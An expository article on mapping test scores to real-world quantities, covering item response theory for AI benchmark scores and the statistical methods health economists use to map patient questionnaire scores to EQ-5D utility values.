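# Mapping benchmark scores to real-world capability levels across the difficulty range

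## Why a test score is not yet a measure of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or items, with a scoring rule. AI developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, usually by the percentage of items each system solved. Governments, companies and the public mostly want to know other things, such as how long a job a system can finish unaided, or how much its help would raise a novice's chance of carrying out a cyberattack. A mapping is a function that turns a test score into an estimate of such a real-world quantity (the target quantity), with a stated uncertainty. Health economists have long built mappings that turn patients' questionnaire answers into values for states of health, but the practice is newer in AI evaluation.

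Getting from the raw results to the target quantity takes three steps. An evaluator first combines the item results into a score. The evaluator then uses a statistical model to infer a latent ability, an unobserved number for the test-taker that accounts for which items it solved. Finally, a mapping relates ability to the target quantity. Some mappings go directly from the score to the target quantity, which leaves the assumptions of the second step implicit.

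### What can go wrong at each link

Adding up correct answers to get a score already assumes a measurement model. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that a sum score assumes every item contributes equally to the estimate of the latent trait. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, identify the practice with classical test theory, an early twentieth-century approach in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error. That error must average out to zero and be unrelated to the true score. Human lapses of attention fit these assumptions fairly well, but the errors of AI systems often do not, because rewording a question, changing the surrounding instructions or using a different sampling setting can push results in one direction. A benchmark usually has only one phrasing of each question. Adding more questions averages out random error, but it does not remove a shift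 that affects all of them.

Inferring ability from test results requires further assumptions. More ability must never lower the chance of solving an item, and a single trait must account for most of the differences between test-takers. Results on different items must also be independent once ability is known, so that each item adds new evidence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had difficulty meeting this last condition in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, asks language models to write, check and repair formal proofs, and in one of its tasks the problems come in families with a shared hidden structure. A model that can use the right trick tends to solve the whole family, so twenty successes may provide little more evidence than one. They fitted a separate statistical model to each family. They also tested only 24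 language models, so the estimates for each item rested on 24 right-or-wrong results.

A test may measure a trait well even if that trait has little to do with the work the score is meant to predict. Exam results predict people's performance in many jobs, but the same correlation need not hold among AI systems. One model's lead over another may not even carry over from one reasoning test to the next. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. But on one of the proof-writing tasks in ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured 6% for o4-mini and 22% for o3.

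### The item response model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate abilities and item difficulties together. The simplest has one parameter per item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

P is the probability that the test-taker solves the item, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. P depends only on the difference θ − b. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half. P approaches 1 as ability rises far above difficulty and 0 as it falls far below, following an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

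The table gives the expected scores of five systems, whose abilities rise in equal steps, on an imaginary benchmark in which every item has difficulty 2. The last column gives the same systems' scores on another imaginary benchmark, in which half the items have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 6.

| Ability | Odds of solving an item of difficulty 2 | Score, all items at difficulty 2 | Score, half at −2 and half at 6 |
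|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 to 1 | 2% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.14 to 1 | 12% | 44% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 56% |
| 6 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 75% |

The five systems are evenly spaced in ability. On the first benchmark, their scores rise by 10, 38, 38 and 10 points, so a chart would suggest a breakthrough in the middle followed by a slowdown. On the second, the gains are 19, 6, 6 and 19 points, and a chart would suggest a stall followed by a surge. The second benchmark has a coverage gap, a stretch of the difficulty scale without items, at the level of the middle systems. Both benchmarks rank the systems in the same order, and the sizes of the gains differ only because the benchmarks use different items.

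Real items also differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers. The two-parameter model therefore multiplies the margin by a discrimination a, which sets the steepness of the curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty solves it 62% of the time if the item's discrimination, a, is 0.5, and 95% of the time if a is 3. In the one-parameter model, the number of solved items contains all the information about ability in the results, so two systems with equal scores on the same items have equal estimated abilities. When items differ in discrimination, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates because their errors fall on different items, as Jo and Wilson note.

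Multiple-choice tests need one more parameter, since a test-taker with no relevant ability still gets some answers right. The three-parameter model adds a guessing probability c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With four answer options, the guessing parameter c is about 0.25, so a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) brought this three-parameter curve to the evaluation of language systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the research institute Epoch AI uses the two-parameter curve for its capabilities index, treating each benchmark as a single item.

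### Item information, floor and ceiling

An evaluator learns most from a result that could have gone either way. If a strong system solves an easy item, the result adds almost nothing, because nearly any system of its class would have solved it. Evaluators can quantify this with IRT, which treats a single result as a biased coin toss with probability p of success and variance p(1 − p). In the one-parameter model, the rate at which p rises with ability, which is the slope of the S-curve, is also p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information a result carries about ability as the squared slope divided by the variance, which is again p(1 − p). With a discrimination parameter a, it is a²p(1 − p).

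This quantity peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. It falls to about 0.10 when p is 12% or 88%, and to less than 0.02 when p is 2% or 98%. One item at the test-taker's own level therefore gives about as much information as fourteen items four units above or below it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of a ProofGrid item with difficulty 1.19 and discrimination 1.53. Its information is 0.58 for a model of ability 1.2, roughly that of Google's Gemini 3, and below 0.08 for a model of ability −1, roughly that of xAI's Grok-3.

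Information adds up over independent items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 items at difficulty 2, the standard error is 0.2 for a system of ability 2 and 0.75, nearly four times as large, for systems of ability −2 or 6. The formula stops being useful beyond that range. A system of ability 8 would solve all 100 items in 78% of attempts, and a system of ability 10 in 97%, so a perfect score rules out weak systems but sets no upper limit on a system's ability.

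Differences in ability barely show near a test's floor and ceiling, the lowest and highest scores it can give. A system that scores zero might be able to answer slightly easier items, or it might be hopeless at the whole subject. A perfect score similarly leaves open how well the system would do on harder items. Guessing makes this problem worse at the floor, because on a four-option test every system far below the items' difficulty scores about 25%, however far below it is.

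A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its maximum. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored 87.6%, 91% and 91.5%. On a proof-writing task in ProofGrid, the same three models scored 35%, 94% and 49%. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so the comparison is imperfect, but MATH 500 had little room to show a large difference even if there was one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a benchmark becomes obsolete only when most models score above 90%, and that a few models near the top do no harm as long as the test still separates the rest. That standard is reasonable for ranking a broad field, but a benchmark used to estimate what the newest systems can do has already failed when only the top two or three reach the ceiling, because those are the systems being estimated.

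Evaluators usually respond with a harder benchmark, but *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that a human baseline on the old test is then of little use. The same is true of any other real-world quantity that researchers had tied to the old scores.

### Ordinal scales, interval scales and the "no good y-axis" argument

The worked example assumed that equal steps in θ are equal steps in ability, which is valid only for some types of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any transformation that keeps the order preserves the information. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, and only the unit and the zero point can be changed. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies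 this classification to AI. It classifies leaderboard rankings as ordinal, and training time and energy use as ratio. It lists an IRT capability score as interval, but labels it "hypothetical".

The caution is justified because test results don't determine the spacing between abilities. Replacing every ability θ with e^θ and every difficulty b with e^b turns the one-parameter model into P = θ / (θ + b) in the new numbers. Both versions give the same probability for every test-taker on every item, so no test results could favour one over the other. But the five equally spaced abilities in the table become 0.14, 1, 7.4, 55 and 403, which are in the same order but no longer equally spaced. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) makes such a change deliberately, converting the latent scale of any fitted IRT model into one with an absolute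 zero to make scores easier to interpret.

In the one-parameter model, a one-unit step in θ multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7, on every item. This is a good reason to prefer the original θ scale. The reason is weaker when items differ in discrimination, because the same step then multiplies the odds by different factors on different items. The model also doesn't imply that doubling the odds of solving a test item doubles anything outside the test.

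*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) sets out in full the "no good y-axis" argument, which starts from the difference between a test score and capability. To claim that AI is improving exponentially, or that progress has hit a wall, one needs an interval scale of capability for the vertical axis of the chart. Every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it, and nobody knows the shape of the relation. A small step in score may therefore be a large step in capability, or the reverse, and bends in a chart of scores may reflect the measure as easily as the systems. The shape of the relation probably also varies with the use. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent in reliability may be what counts, while a system that made scientific breakthroughs in a few percent of its attempts would already be transformative.

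An earlier post on the same theme, *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, attributes the problem to how designers assemble benchmarks. They choose tasks and weights for many reasons, but even spacing is seldom one of them. A new model that solves 60 more problems on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, gets the same score whether its general skill jumped or it learned the one technique those 60 problems had in common.

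Comparisons of rank mostly remain valid despite this, since a higher score is still evidence of a more capable system as long as scores rise with capability. Ranking can fail, though, when capability has several dimensions. The same post describes one model that solves about 40% of FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 20% of the hardest, and another that solves 60% and 5%, so neither is simply better at mathematics. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models seemed to differ in this way when the post appeared. Claims that a model has reached a milestone also remain valid, because they don't need a scale.

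The argument also leaves predictions of a concrete quantity intact, which matters most for mappings. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* largely accepts measures with natural units, such as how much faster people finish a task with AI help. Lewis is stricter and doubts that capability is proportional even to those. But a mapping can work without a unit for capability in general, as long as the score has a stable relation to a quantity with its own unit, such as minutes, money or a probability. If the score stretches one region and compresses another, a curve fitted to enough observations will reflect that, so the argument applies again only where observations are lacking.

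### Calibration, extrapolation and two kinds of thin data

Calibrating a scale means fixing its numbers against known cases. For a test, this means estimating the items' parameters from a population's answers and discarding items that do not fit. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* warns that the resulting abilities are on the scale of that population. Difficulties estimated from language models therefore may not hold for human workers. For a mapping, calibration means fitting the curve to anchor points, where both the score and the target quantity are known or experts have judged them. (In forecasting, calibration instead means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) Using the curve between anchor points is interpolation, and using it beyond them is extrapolation.

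The choice of ability scale causes moderate errors when interpolating between measured systems and can make extrapolation beyond them useless. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system of ability θ = 0 saves a specialist 10 minutes per task and a system of ability θ = 2 saves 20 minutes. For a system of ability 1, a straight line in θ predicts a saving of 15 minutes, and a straight line in e^θ predicts about 13. For a system of ability 6, the first line predicts 40 minutes and the second about 640. Both lines pass exactly through the two known points, and the test results fit both scales equally well. Choosing between them would require an observation near ability 6 or a good theory of why the relation should be straight on one of the scales.

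Data are sparse when a range contains too few observations to fix the curve there. One cause is a shortage of items. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) built a test of sequence puzzles and estimated each puzzle's difficulty, in bits, from the effort of searching for the rule behind the sequence. Of the 51 items certified with his main reference model, 19 lie below 50 bits and only 6 between 50 and 100. The average accuracy of the six strongest AI models he tested drops from 98% to 67% between those two bands, so the estimate of where they begin to fail depends on just six puzzles. He computes difficulty in advance because item response theory (IRT) cannot place an item that no test-taker has solved. The results show that such an item is too hard for everyone so far, but not by how much. Five of his ten hardest items were solved by none of the twelve models he tested.

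There are also too few cases in which anyone has observed the target quantity. This shortage tends to be worst for the newest systems, which have had little time in real use, and for catastrophic harms, which everyone hopes will never happen. Adding test items does not fix it. The variance of the predicted target quantity is roughly k²·SE² + V, where k is the slope of the mapping at a given ability, SE is the standard error of the ability estimate, and V is the variance that comes from not knowing the mapping. Writing a thousand new items at the right difficulty can shrink the first term almost to nothing, but it does not reduce V.

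## From patient questionnaires to health utility: regression and its errors

A health service that pays for both arthritis drugs and heart surgery has to measure their benefits in a common unit. Many use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies time lived by health utility, a number that represents how good a state of health is. Full health has a utility of 1, being dead has 0, and states that people judge worse than death have negative values. Four years at a utility of 0.5 equal two QALYs.

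Clinical trials often record outcomes other than health utility. An arthritis trial may use the Health Assessment Questionnaire (HAQ), which scores disability from 0 (none) to 3 (extreme), but the score doesn't measure how many years of life an improvement is worth. Analysts look for a second dataset in which patients completed both the HAQ and a utility questionnaire, fit a curve to it, and use the curve to predict the utilities missing from the trial. Hernández Alava, Wailoo and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping clinical outcomes to generic preference-based outcome measures*, list other reasons for mapping in this way. A trial may have used a utility questionnaire that the national authority does not accept, or may have been too short or too small to cover every state of health in the economic analysis. They cite a 2013 review of 79 appraisals by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for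 the National Health Service in England, in which 22% relied on mapping.

The datasets behind these mappings can be large, and they contain both the questionnaire score and the health utility for the same people. AI evaluators seldom have such data, so each method's errors are easier to see in health research than in AI evaluation.

### EQ-5D and its value sets

EQ-5D is the most widely used utility questionnaire. Patients describe their health on five dimensions. In the older three-level version, they report no, some or extreme problems on each, which gives 243 possible states. A value set assigns a utility to every state. For the UK set, researchers asked 3,395 members of the public to value 42 states by time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in the impaired state. If ten years in a state are as good as six in full health, its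 utility is 0.6. A regression on these answers supplied the full set of values, so the utilities that a mapping predicts are themselves partly model estimates.

The resulting formula, which Badia, Roset and colleagues (2013) print in *Mapping CushingQOL scores to EQ-5D utility values*, starts from 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem:

| Dimension | Some problems | Extreme problems |
|---|---|---|
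| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.314 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.214 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.386 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.236 |

It also subtracts 0.081 once if the patient has any problem, and a further 0.269 once if any problem is extreme. A patient with some problems in usual activities and none elsewhere has a utility of 1 − 0.081 − 0.036 = 0.883, the highest value below full health. Extreme problems on all five dimensions give a utility of −0.594.

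These rules give utilities an awkward distribution. It has a hard limit at each end, many patients are exactly at 1, and no patient can score between 0.883 and 1. The one-off deductions also help create separate peaks. A patient whose only complaint is pain has a utility of 0.796 if the pain is moderate and 0.264 if it is extreme, with no possible value in between.

The newer five-level version has 3,125 states and a smaller gap at the top. In the English value set, utilities run from −0.285 to 1, and the next value below full health is 0.950. *Generating EQ-5D-5L health utility scores from BASDAI and BASFI* (Neilson, Jones and colleagues, 2022) still found at least two peaks in 5,122 sets of answers from people with an inflammatory disease of the spine, with 4.4% of the answers at full health.

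### Fitting a straight line

Direct mapping predicts the utility itself from the questionnaire score. The usual method is ordinary least squares, which fits

utility = α + β × score + error

by choosing the α and β that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The model assumes that average utility lies on a straight line. Its standard confidence intervals also assume that patients scatter around the line by the same amount everywhere.

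Neither a straight line nor constant scatter fits a quantity with a ceiling. Average utility has to level off as it approaches 1, and the scatter has to shrink, because no patient can score above 1 to balance those below. Analysts who simulate individual patients by adding normal errors to the line will give some of them utilities above 1 and put others in the gap, where no utility exists.

Badia and colleagues fitted such a model for Cushing's syndrome, a rare hormonal disorder, with data from 128 patients. Their equation starts at 0.835 and subtracts up to three amounts, depending on the answers to three questions about pain, irritability and daily activities. Its predictions run from −0.008 to 0.835, while the patients' actual utilities ran from −0.319 to 1. The average prediction still equals the average utility, 0.548. A narrow range of predictions can have two different causes, so it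 does not by itself show that the model fails at both ends of the scale.

### Shrinkage and the wrong curve

Suppose that nine patients, three at each of three questionnaire scores, have the following utilities (the numbers are invented):

| Score (higher is healthier) | Patients' utilities | Average utility | Least-squares prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
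| 20 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The line passes through all three averages, so its shape is right. But it predicts a utility of 0.2 for the sickest patient, whose utility is 0.0, and 0.8 for the healthiest, whose utility is 1.0. The line predicts the average for patients with a given score, and the sickest patient is below that average for reasons the score does not capture. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, or shrinkage. A larger sample would estimate the averages more precisely, but patients with the same score would still differ just as much.

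The amount of shrinkage depends on the correlation r between score and utility. The variance of the predictions is r² times the variance of the actual values (Fayers and Hays, 2014, *Should Linking Replace Regression When Mapping from Profile-Based Measures to Preference-Based Measures?*). The Cushing's model explains 50.6% of the variance, so the standard deviation of its predictions should be 71% of that of the patients' actual utilities. The reported standard deviations, 0.214 for the predictions and 0.300 for the patients, match that ratio. Any least-squares model that explained the same share of the variance would have narrowed the spread by that much, so the narrowing is not evidence that the line has the wrong shape.

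A wrong shape shows up in the averages instead. Hernández Alava and colleagues fitted a straight line to 100,398 observations from an arthritis databank and compared its predictions with the average utility at four HAQ scores:

| HAQ score (higher is more disabled) | Average utility | Least-squares prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | 0.902 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.426 |
| 3 | −0.073 | 0.189 |

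For the most disabled patients, the line is 0.26 too high on average. This error is the difference between a prediction and a group average, so shrinkage cannot explain it. A curve that bends downwards at the severe end would remove most of the error. At the healthy end, the line is only slightly too high. Hernández Alava and colleagues report that straight lines in most published studies are too low for healthy groups and too high for sick ones, but the direction of the error in a given dataset depends on the shape of the true relation and on where most patients fall along it.

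An analyst can tell the two problems apart by grouping patients by questionnaire score and comparing average predicted and actual utility in each group, which shows whether the curve is wrong. Grouping patients by actual utility can't separate the problems, because even a perfect mapping will overpredict utility for the sickest patients and underpredict it for the healthiest, as in the invented example.

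The distinction matters for decisions about treatments. In the arthritis data, patients with a HAQ score of 2 have an average utility 0.49 higher than patients with a score of 3, but the straight line puts the difference at 0.24. If a drug costing £5,000 a year (an invented price) moved patients from 3 to 2, its cost per QALY would be about £10,000 using the observed averages and £21,000 using the line. Shrinkage alone doesn't distort the cost per QALY in this way when the economic analysis needs only group averages, because total QALYs depend on average utility, not its spread.

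With enough patients at every score, an analyst can skip the regression and use the average utility at each score. Wailoo, Hernandez Alava and colleagues (2017) accept this approach in *Mapping to Estimate Health State Utility from Non-Preference-Based Outcome Measures*, good-practice guidance for the professional society ISPOR. Regression is needed when the mapping must include other variables, such as age, or cover health states missing from the data.

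### Models with a ceiling

The Tobit model keeps the straight line but caps utility at 1 to account for the many patients at full health. It assumes a hidden variable that follows the line with normal errors of constant variance. The observed utility equals this variable when it is below 1, and equals 1 otherwise.

Some critics object that Tobit is a model for censored data, such as a survey that records all high incomes as "above the limit". Those people have real incomes above the limit, whereas no patient has a utility above 1. Hernández Alava and colleagues answer that the economist James Tobin designed the model for spending on durable goods, which cannot fall below zero and where a recorded zero is the true amount. The equations are the same in both cases, but the correct prediction differs. Suppose the model's hidden variable has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for patients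 with a certain score. If the data were censored, the correct prediction would be 0.95. Because utilities cannot exceed 1, the analyst has to count hidden values above 1 as 1 before averaging, which gives 0.89.

The distribution that Tobit assumes still has no gap and only one peak. In the same example, it places 23% of patients between 0.883 and 1, where the UK three-level value set has no values. Tobit's estimates of the regression line can also be wrong if the errors are not normal or their spread varies with the score.

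Censored least absolute deviations (CLAD) drops those two assumptions. It minimises absolute instead of squared errors, so it models the median, and it caps the fitted line at 1. The median is convenient near a ceiling because it does not depend on how far above the ceiling the hidden values would lie. But QALY calculations require the mean. If three patients with the same score have utilities of 1, 1 and 0.2, their median is 1 and their mean is 0.73. Once more than half of the patients with a given score are in full health, the median is 1 however ill the others are. CLAD also does not model the gap or the separate peaks.

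Wailoo and colleagues cite studies in which both Tobit and CLAD models made the usual error of predicting utilities that were too low for mild illness and too high for severe illness. Each model accounts for only one or two features of the distribution, so later researchers turned to mixture models, which combine several distributions.

### Response mapping

Response mapping avoids the awkward distribution by predicting the patient's answers instead of the utility. The analyst first fits a model for each EQ-5D dimension that gives the probability of every possible answer. A common choice is the ordered probit, which calculates a hidden severity from the questionnaire score, adds a normal error, and uses cut points to divide the severity scale into no, some and extreme problems. This is similar to item response theory, with cut points in place of item difficulties.

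In the second step, the analyst multiplies the utility of each health state by its predicted probability and adds the results. Suppose pain is the only problem a patient might have, with a 30% chance of no pain, 60% of some pain and 10% of extreme pain. Under the UK value set, the expected utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.796 + 0.1 × 0.264 = 0.80. The prediction always stays within the permitted range, and the statistical model does not have to reproduce the gaps and peaks because they come from the value set.

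The calculation is harder when several dimensions are uncertain, because the formula makes some deductions only once, however many dimensions trigger them. If a patient has a 20% chance of extreme pain and a 20% chance of extreme anxiety, the chance of the 0.269 deduction is 36% if the two are independent and 20% if they always occur together. The expected deduction differs by 0.043, which is why Wailoo and colleagues advise analysts to model the correlation between answers.

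Separating the two steps lets an analyst in another country keep the first and apply a different value set in the second. It also requires more data, because an analyst cannot estimate when patients will report extreme problems with self-care if hardly anyone in the dataset does.

Comparisons of response mapping with other methods have given mixed results. *Predicting preference-based utility values using partial proportional odds models* (Ara, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) found that response mapping reproduced the actual distribution of utilities in Health Survey for England data more accurately than least squares did. In the three case studies where Hernández Alava and colleagues could test response mapping, it did less well than the best direct methods. They could not test it in the others, partly because some answers were too rare. Neilson and colleagues also ranked it behind their mixture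 models in the spinal disease data.

### Which methods analysts have used

Dakin (2013), in *Review of studies mapping from quality of life or clinical measures*, searched for mappings to EQ-5D that other researchers could reuse. She found 90 studies with 121 algorithms, counting each source questionnaire mapped in a given dataset as one algorithm. Of the 90 studies, 72 (80%) tried least squares or a similar linear model, and 35 used no other method. Twenty (22%) used response mapping, 16 used CLAD and 14 used Tobit, with many studies trying more than one method. Of the algorithms, 17% were based on fewer than 200 observations. Dakin noted that least squares often predicted well, but she regarded any mapping as second best to giving patients EQ-5D directly.

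Her review is now mainly of historical interest. According to Hernández Alava and colleagues, the online database that grew from it contained 182 published studies after its 2019 update. But they also cite a later systematic review in which least squares was still the most common method, used at least 75% of the time for every utility questionnaire covered.

### Linking instead of regression

Fayers and Hays argue that regression is the wrong tool for mapping altogether, and they take their alternative from educational testing. Suppose that an examination board assigns students at random to exam X or exam Y and wants to put all the results on one scale. If it predicts Y scores from X scores by regression, the best students who took X receive lower marks than equally good students who took Y, and the weakest receive higher ones. Linking avoids this by matching the two distributions. Equipercentile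 linking gives a student in the top 5% on X the score that marks the top 5% on Y. The simpler linear version matches only the mean and standard deviation:

linked utility = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X) × (score − μ_X)

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the utilities (Y) and scores (X). The regression line has the same form, except that its slope is multiplied by r, so linking removes the shrinkage. Linking is also symmetrical, so converting a score to a utility and back returns the original score, which two separate regressions would not do.

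Fayers and Hays also warn of false precision. With a correlation of 0.7, the predicted utilities have only 49% of the true variance, and confidence intervals calculated from them are 70% of the proper width. Hernández Alava and colleagues respond to this complaint, though not to the case for linking itself. The regression line gives average utilities, they argue, and an analyst who needs the spread of individual utilities should also include the error term. In one of their arthritis models, the predictions alone had a variance of 0.036, against 0.070 in the data, and adding the error term raised it to 0.068.

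Fayers and Hays themselves recommend regression rather than linking for predicting outcomes. Linking matches a score to the utility at the same position in the utility distribution. Regression estimates the average utility of patients with that score, which is what most cost-effectiveness models require. In the example of nine patients, linear linking turns scores of 0 and 20 into utilities of 0.14 and 0.86, although the averages are 0.2 and 0.8. A treatment that moved patients from 0 to 20 would therefore appear to raise utility by 0.72 instead of 0.6. Linking also gives all patients with the same score the same utility, so it matches the overall spread of utilities but doesn't reproduce the differences between those patients.

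The argument for linking is stronger when an analyst pools trials that measured EQ-5D directly with trials that did not, because utilities shrunk by regression are not on a comparable scale to measured ones. Regression also shrinks its predictions towards the average of the dataset used to fit it, which may be the wrong average for a trial with much sicker patients. Hernández Alava and colleagues found that such mismatches, and measurement error in the questionnaires, could cause substantial bias. Linking has the same problem, because its means and standard deviations also come from a particular population. Fayers and Hays therefore require a linking function to hold across different groups of patients. They also require a correlation of at least 0.70, which as many as half of the published mappings would not meet.

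Some later studies combine regression with linear equating. Hays, Revicki, Fayers and colleagues used regression to select the predictors of another utility measure, then applied linear equating to undo the shrinkage. Lamu (2020), in *Does linear equating improve prediction in mapping?*, did the same for 943 people with heart disease and reported that the equated predictions were equivalent to the observed utilities. Equating guarantees that the mean and standard deviation agree, so this does not show that predictions for individual patients improved. With a least-squares model, equating makes them less accurate. Lamu's model explained 58% of the variance in the English utilities, and stretching its predictions to the full spread raises their typical error (the root mean square) by about 6%.

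## Mixture models for health utility, and how a mapping is checked

The adjusted limited dependent variable mixture model (ALDVMM) allows for the separate peaks and the gap that the Tobit model misses. Health economists in Sheffield published it in 2012 for the UK values of the three-level EQ-5D, and Hernández Alava and colleagues later extended it to other utility questionnaires.

### Building the model step by step

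The model starts with several normal distributions, called components. In component c, the hidden utility of a patient with questionnaire score x has mean μ_c = α_c + β_c·x and standard deviation σ_c, so each component has its own straight line relating mean utility to score. Two normal curves added together can have a flat top, a long tail on one side or two separate peaks, depending on how far apart they are and how much weight each has. The components need not correspond to real groups of patients. A distribution with two peaks may need more than two components, because a lopsided peak can require two by itself.

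Next, the model gives each patient a probability of belonging to each component. The probabilities depend on the patient's score through a multinomial logit, which extends the logistic curve to more than two outcomes:

p_c = exp(γ_c + δ_c·x) / Σ_j exp(γ_j + δ_j·x)

The analyst sets γ and δ to zero for one component, because only the differences between components matter.

Finally, the model converts the hidden utility y* into a value that a patient can actually have. With the UK three-level values, the rules are:

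- if y* is above 0.883, utility is 1
- if y* is −0.594 or lower, utility is −0.594
- otherwise, utility is y*

The first rule creates both the peak at full health and the gap below it. For other questionnaires, the analyst substitutes their own limits.

The average utility within a component follows from these rules. Let u = (0.883 − μ_c)/σ_c and l = (−0.594 − μ_c)/σ_c. Then:

E_c = [1 − Φ(u)] − 0.594·Φ(l) + μ_c·[Φ(u) − Φ(l)] + σ_c·[φ(l) − φ(u)]

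Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, and φ is the height of its curve there. The first term covers patients at full health, the second covers those in the worst state, and the last two cover everyone in between. The predicted utility is the sum of p_c·E_c over all components.

Suppose a mapping from the HAQ disability score has two components (all numbers are invented). The mild component has mean 0.85 − 0.10 × HAQ and standard deviation 0.10. The severe component has mean 0.30 − 0.10 × HAQ and standard deviation 0.20. The probability of the severe component is 1/(1 + e^−(1.5 × HAQ − 3)).

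For a patient with a HAQ score of 1, the mild component has a hidden mean of 0.75. About 9.2% of it lies above 0.883 and moves to 1, and practically none of it reaches the worst state. Its average utility is therefore 0.092 + 0.75 × 0.908 − 0.10 × 0.165 = 0.756. The severe component averages 0.200 and has a probability of 18.2%, so the prediction is 0.818 × 0.756 + 0.182 × 0.200 = 0.655. The same calculation gives the other rows:

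| HAQ score | Probability of severe component | Average, mild component | Average, severe component | Predicted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.868 | 0.300 | 0.841 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.756 | 0.200 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.651 | 0.100 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.100 |

Both components fall by only 0.10 per point of disability, but the prediction falls by 0.19 over the first point and by about 0.28 over each of the next two. The extra fall comes from patients moving into the severe component. A mixture can therefore follow a curve in the data, even though each component is a straight line. It also predicts that 35% of patients are in full health at a HAQ score of 0 and 7.5% at a score of 1.

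To fit the model, software searches for the parameters that make the observed utilities most probable. Each patient contributes one of three terms to the likelihood:

- full health: Σ p_c·[1 − Φ(u_c)]
- worst state: Σ p_c·Φ(l_c)
- any other utility y: Σ p_c·φ((y − μ_c)/σ_c)/σ_c

The software maximises the sum of the logarithms of these terms. The search can stop at a local maximum, where every small change makes the fit worse but a better solution exists elsewhere. Analysts therefore restart the search from many random points and keep the best result. Gray, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2018), in *Development of Methods for the Mapping of Utilities Using Mixture Models*, found false solutions of this kind in data from people with asthma. These solutions matched the number of patients in full health very well, but their predicted averages were clearly wrong. A component can also collapse onto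 a single utility value, so that its variance approaches zero and the likelihood grows without limit.

### The beta-based mixture

The beta distribution lies between two fixed limits and can be shaped like a bell, a J or a U, depending on its mean and precision. The standard version runs from 0 to 1, so the analyst rescales utilities to fit. Some earlier studies instead set all negative utilities to zero, which treats states worse than death as equal to death. A single beta distribution cannot reproduce the separate peaks in utility data, so Hernández Alava and colleagues combined several.

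The beta distribution cannot include observations exactly at its limits. If there are only a few, the analyst can move them slightly inwards. If there are many, the model needs a separate probability for each value where patients pile up:

E = P₁ + τ·P_τ + b·P_b + (1 − P₁ − P_τ − P_b)·Σ p_c·m_c

τ is the highest utility below full health, and b is the lowest possible utility. P₁, P_τ and P_b are the probabilities that utility is exactly 1, τ and b, and m_c is the mean of beta component c. The three probabilities depend on the patient's score through a second multinomial logit.

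The beta-based mixture is the better choice when many patients are exactly at τ and the sample is large enough to estimate the extra parameters. The ALDVMM needs no separate equation for patients at full health, because it models them as the upper tail of the same components that generate everyone else. Gray and her co-authors advise against adding a probability at any single value just because it improves the fit, since this can tailor the model to one sample.

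### Checks beyond the average error

Most mapping studies choose a model by its typical error or its mean absolute error. These figures hardly differ between good and bad models, because most of the error comes from differences between patients with the same score. The mean error is even less useful, because least squares makes it zero in the fitted sample, even for a model with no predictors.

Hernández Alava and colleagues demonstrated this with 3,000 patients from their arthritis databank. They used three models to predict utility from age, sex, disability and pain. The typical error was 0.171 for a straight line, 0.168 for a model with one beta distribution and a separate probability of full health, and 0.165 for a three-component ALDVMM. They then made two plots for each model.

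The first plot compared average predicted and observed utility in groups of patients with similar disability. The straight line and the single beta model both overpredicted for the most disabled groups, while the ALDVMM showed no systematic error. The second plot compared the real distribution of utilities with the distribution for individual patients simulated from each model. Simulating a patient from an ALDVMM involves drawing a component, then a hidden utility, and then applying the limits. The straight line produced many patients with utilities well above 1. The beta model matched the top of the distribution but did not reproduce the cluster of patients below 0.5.

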